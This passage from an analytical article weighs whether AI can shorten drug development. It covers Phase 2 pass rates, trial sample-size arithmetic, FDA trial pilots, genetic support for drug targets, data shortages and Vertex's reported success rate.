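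Faster discovery doesn't by itself increase the number of successful drugs. If a company starts ten programs a year and each takes 18 months less, its approvals come earlier, but it gets no more of them per year unless it uses the savings to start more programs.

Raising the Phase 2 success rate has a different effect. At Chancellor's pass rates, one approval takes about seven Phase 2 trials, so 100 of them lead to about 14 approved drugs. If the Phase 2 pass rate rose from 28% to 40%, the result would be about 20:

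100 × 0.40 × 0.55 × 0.918 ≈ 20

That is 43% more approved drugs from the same number of Phase 2 trials. This slightly overstates the improvement, because 12 more candidates would need Phase 3 trials. If the total number of trials across all three phases stayed the same, approvals would rise by about 38%.

A Phase 2 trial costs about $13 million on average, according to Santoro, so the higher pass rate would also cut companies' Phase 2 spending per approved drug from about $92 million to $64 million.

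### Whether proof in people sets the pace

The executives' main argument is that trials in people, which show whether a drug works, set the pace of drug development. By Deep Phenotype's figures, following patients takes 54 months and reviewing the results takes 16. Even if AI reduced the time for discovery, animal tests and the running of trials to nothing, those two steps would still take 70 months, or almost six years. Under current trial methods, then, Yancopoulos is right that AI won't shrink 15 years of work into five.

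Altshuler told BioCentury that drug development requires "500 things" to go right, so speeding up one of them may not shorten the whole process.

But some of the 54 months are avoidable. Patients join a trial gradually, so some are already taking the drug while others are still being recruited, and Deep Phenotype counts this overlap as follow-up time. A trial that recruits for two years and follows each patient for one year lasts three years, though only one year is needed to observe the drug's effect on a patient.

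How long it takes to test a drug in patients also depends on the disease. BenevolentAI began looking for a COVID-19 drug in January 2020, and the FDA authorized the one it identified, baricitinib, for emergency use that November. Testing in patients still determined the timeline, but it went quickly because researchers already had safety data for the drug and patients recovered or died within weeks. Testing a drug meant to slow kidney disease or Alzheimer's takes longer because those diseases progress slowly.

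Optimists argue that larger effects would allow smaller trials, that regulators can change how trials work, and that better targets would mean fewer failures.

### Larger effects and smaller trials

The number of patients a trial needs depends on how large the drug's benefit is compared with the natural variation between patients. For a measurement such as kidney function, the approximate number needed in each of two equal groups is

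n ≈ 21 × (σ / δ)²

where δ is the average benefit and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients' results vary. This gives the trial a 90% chance of detecting a real benefit. Because the ratio is squared, a drug with twice the benefit needs only a quarter as many patients.

If a kidney drug's benefit is a quarter of the standard deviation, its trial needs about 336 patients per group, or 672 in all. At 20 new patients a month, recruitment takes about 34 months, and following the last patient for a year brings the total to 46. A drug with twice the benefit would need only 168 patients in all and about 20 months. That would save more than two years, a bigger saving than cutting discovery time in half.

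AI could also make measurements more consistent, which would reduce the standard deviation, σ. OpenAI notes that in December 2025 the FDA qualified its first AI tool for drug development, AIM-NASH, which helps assess liver disease in trials. Qualification lets developers use the tool for that purpose, but it doesn't show that trials have become shorter.

The need for safety data limits how far trials can shrink. Zasocitinib cleared skin so much better than placebo that about 13 patients per group would have been enough to show the difference. Takeda's two pivotal trials had 1,801 patients, partly because they also compared the drug with apremilast and had to look for uncommon side effects. International guidelines generally call for about 1,500 people to have taken a drug before approval if it is meant for long-term use in conditions that aren't life-threatening. Smaller trials are therefore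 more realistic for rare or deadly diseases than for psoriasis.

### Changes to the rules

Regulators can shorten some waits that have nothing to do with biology. On 15 September 2026, the FDA (2026) announced the final design of a pilot to speed up the start of first human trials. Drug companies will work with outside research institutions that advise on toxicology, manufacturing and trial plans. These may include academic medical centres and contract research organizations. The companies will submit parts of their application as they finish them, and the FDA will review each part as it arrives, so it can raise problems before the formal 30-day review begins.

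The FDA's expedited IND pilot aims to save 6 to 12 months, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA unveils framework for its expedited IND pilot* (2026). That would be 4–8% of a 12-year program. The FDA planned to notify successful applicants by 18 December, so the pilot had produced no results by early December. The pilot doesn't depend on AI and doesn't change Phases 2 and 3.

A more ambitious US program, SURPASS, would change the trials themselves. *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials* (Owens, 2026) reports that the federal health research agency ARPA-H will fund teams for five years to test "phaseless" trials, which would use fewer patients and analyze data as they arrive. The Department of Health and Human Services is also considering whether to end the traditional phases, according to *HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials* (Jensen, 2026).

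A phaseless trial could start with a few patients, drop doses that don't work and keep enrolling without a break. That would avoid gaps like the one between rentosertib's Phase 2a and Phase 3 trials, which lasted more than two years. SURPASS's manager said there was no reason the program couldn't halve timelines, but also that the savings were hard to quantify, so halving is best read as a goal.

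The FDA is running a separate pilot of real-time trials, but according to Schell in *3 Views From Inside FDA's RTCT Pilot*, questions remain about governance and oversight. The agency has also proposed a pilot on using AI in early trials. RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* reports that companies and academics asked for clearer objectives and specific measures of success. Without these, it will be hard to tell whether AI saved any time.

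The FDA's January 2025 guidance on AI, still a draft in mid-2026, has a seven-step process for checking whether an AI model's results are reliable enough to support a decision about a drug, according to pharmaphorum's *Regulating the invisible hand*. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* lists ten principles that the agency published with its European counterpart in January 2026. Clear rules may encourage companies to use AI in trials, but companies still have to run them.

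### Better targets and genetic evidence

The argument that better targets would mean fewer failures has the strongest evidence. Insitro's *Introducing Deep Phenotype* cites a study of 640 drugs that entered pivotal trials between 1998 and 2008. More than half failed, and 57% of the failures were for lack of efficacy and 17% for safety. Koller objects that much AI drug design produces "better keys" for the "wrong locks", in the paper's words.

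Drugmakers have improved their molecules before. In 1991, about 40% of drug failures occurred because the body absorbed or processed the drug badly. Better laboratory tests had reduced that share to about 10% by 2000, but failures for lack of efficacy did not become less common.

Human genetics can help researchers choose better targets. Some people inherit a variant that makes a protein less active, much as a drug would. If they rarely get a disease, blocking that protein may prevent or treat the disease. The variant is present from conception, so the disease can't have caused it, whereas disease might have caused the high enzyme level in the kidney example. Inheritance also distributes variants partly by chance, so comparing people with and without the variant somewhat resembles a randomized trial.

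Drugs with genetic support are 2.6 times as likely to succeed in trials as those without it. The ratio is 3.7 for diseases caused by a single gene, where the link between gene and disease is clearest. If a drug without genetic support had a 6% chance of approval, one with average support would have about a 16% chance, so about five in six such drugs would still fail. A gene variant that someone carries for life may prevent a disease that a drug can't reverse once it has begun.

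AstraZeneca's experience suggests that companies can act on this kind of evidence. The company began to check more carefully whether a target was valid, whether enough of the drug reached it and whether the trial had the right patients. The share of its candidates that successfully completed Phase 3 rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. Because it changed several things at once, the result doesn't isolate the effect of better targets.

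None of this shows that AI is good at choosing drug targets. BEN-2293 and VRG50635 are among the clearest tests so far, and both failed. Genetics may give AI better evidence, but researchers had already used genetics successfully without modern AI.

### The shortage of human data

AI does best when it has plenty of relevant data, a clear goal and quick, reliable feedback, according to Shaywitz. Protein folding met all these conditions. It follows much the same rules in every species, so AlphaFold could learn from bacterial, plant and animal proteins together.

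Human diseases are harder to study in other species. Mice don't normally develop the protein deposits seen in Alzheimer's disease, and the two most widely used types of mice engineered to develop them reproduce only about 30% of the protein changes seen in patients. Researchers can't routinely take brain samples from living people, and they may wait years to learn whether a treatment helped.

To learn what causes what in a cell, researchers have to change something, such as switching off a gene, and measure the result. Most collections of measurements from individual human cells instead describe cells as they are. The largest public collection held 169 million cells in October 2024, or about 94 million without duplicates.

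People have about 19,400 protein-coding genes, and one atlas identified 475 types of cell. Switching off each gene in each type would require

19,400 × 475 ≈ 9.2 million

different experiments. Deep Phenotype puts the shortfall at about a thousandfold. That may be too pessimistic, because its own list includes a 2026 dataset from the company Xaira that covers nearly the whole genome in 16 kinds of cell or growing condition. If each counts as a cell type, that is about 310,000 combinations, or 3% of the total.

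The data are also growing quickly. A leading genetic experiment in 2022 covered 2.5 million cells, and Xaira's covered 25.6 million. This supports Amodei's argument that the missing data will be collected. But changing two genes at once would require thousands of times more experiments, even before researchers varied the dose or the stage of disease. Even a complete set of cell experiments wouldn't show how a whole patient responds over several years.

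### Vertex's 70% success rate

Leiden presents Vertex, which pursues only validated targets, as proof that choosing targets carefully can work. The headline of his November article gives the company's "drug-trial success rate" as over 70%, compared with 10–20% for the industry.

The phrase "drug-trial success rate" could describe individual trials or a drug's whole path from first trial to approval. A company that passed 70% of its trials at each of three phases would get 34% of its drugs through all three (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). The industry figure of 10–20% suggests that Leiden means the whole path, since most estimates for that are below 20%. That range is still high, since his own article puts the failure rate above 90% and Chancellor's data give a success rate of 6.7%.

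If the 70% refers to the whole path, genetic support alone can't explain it, because multiplying Chancellor's average by 2.6 gives only about 17%. Vertex also had an advantage in cystic fibrosis, where it used what it learned from each successful drug to make the next one.

The sample is also small. BioCentury credits Vertex with launching eight drugs since 2011. If those came from 11 attempts, for example, the success rate would be 73%, with a 95% confidence interval of 39–94%. Even the bottom of that range would be far above the industry average.

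Vertex's approach would be harder for the whole industry to copy, because someone has to validate a target before a cautious company can use it. The number of new targets entering the industry's pipeline fell from around 100 a year before the pandemic to 30 in 2024. AI could be more valuable in finding targets that nobody has validated, but those are also the most likely to fail.
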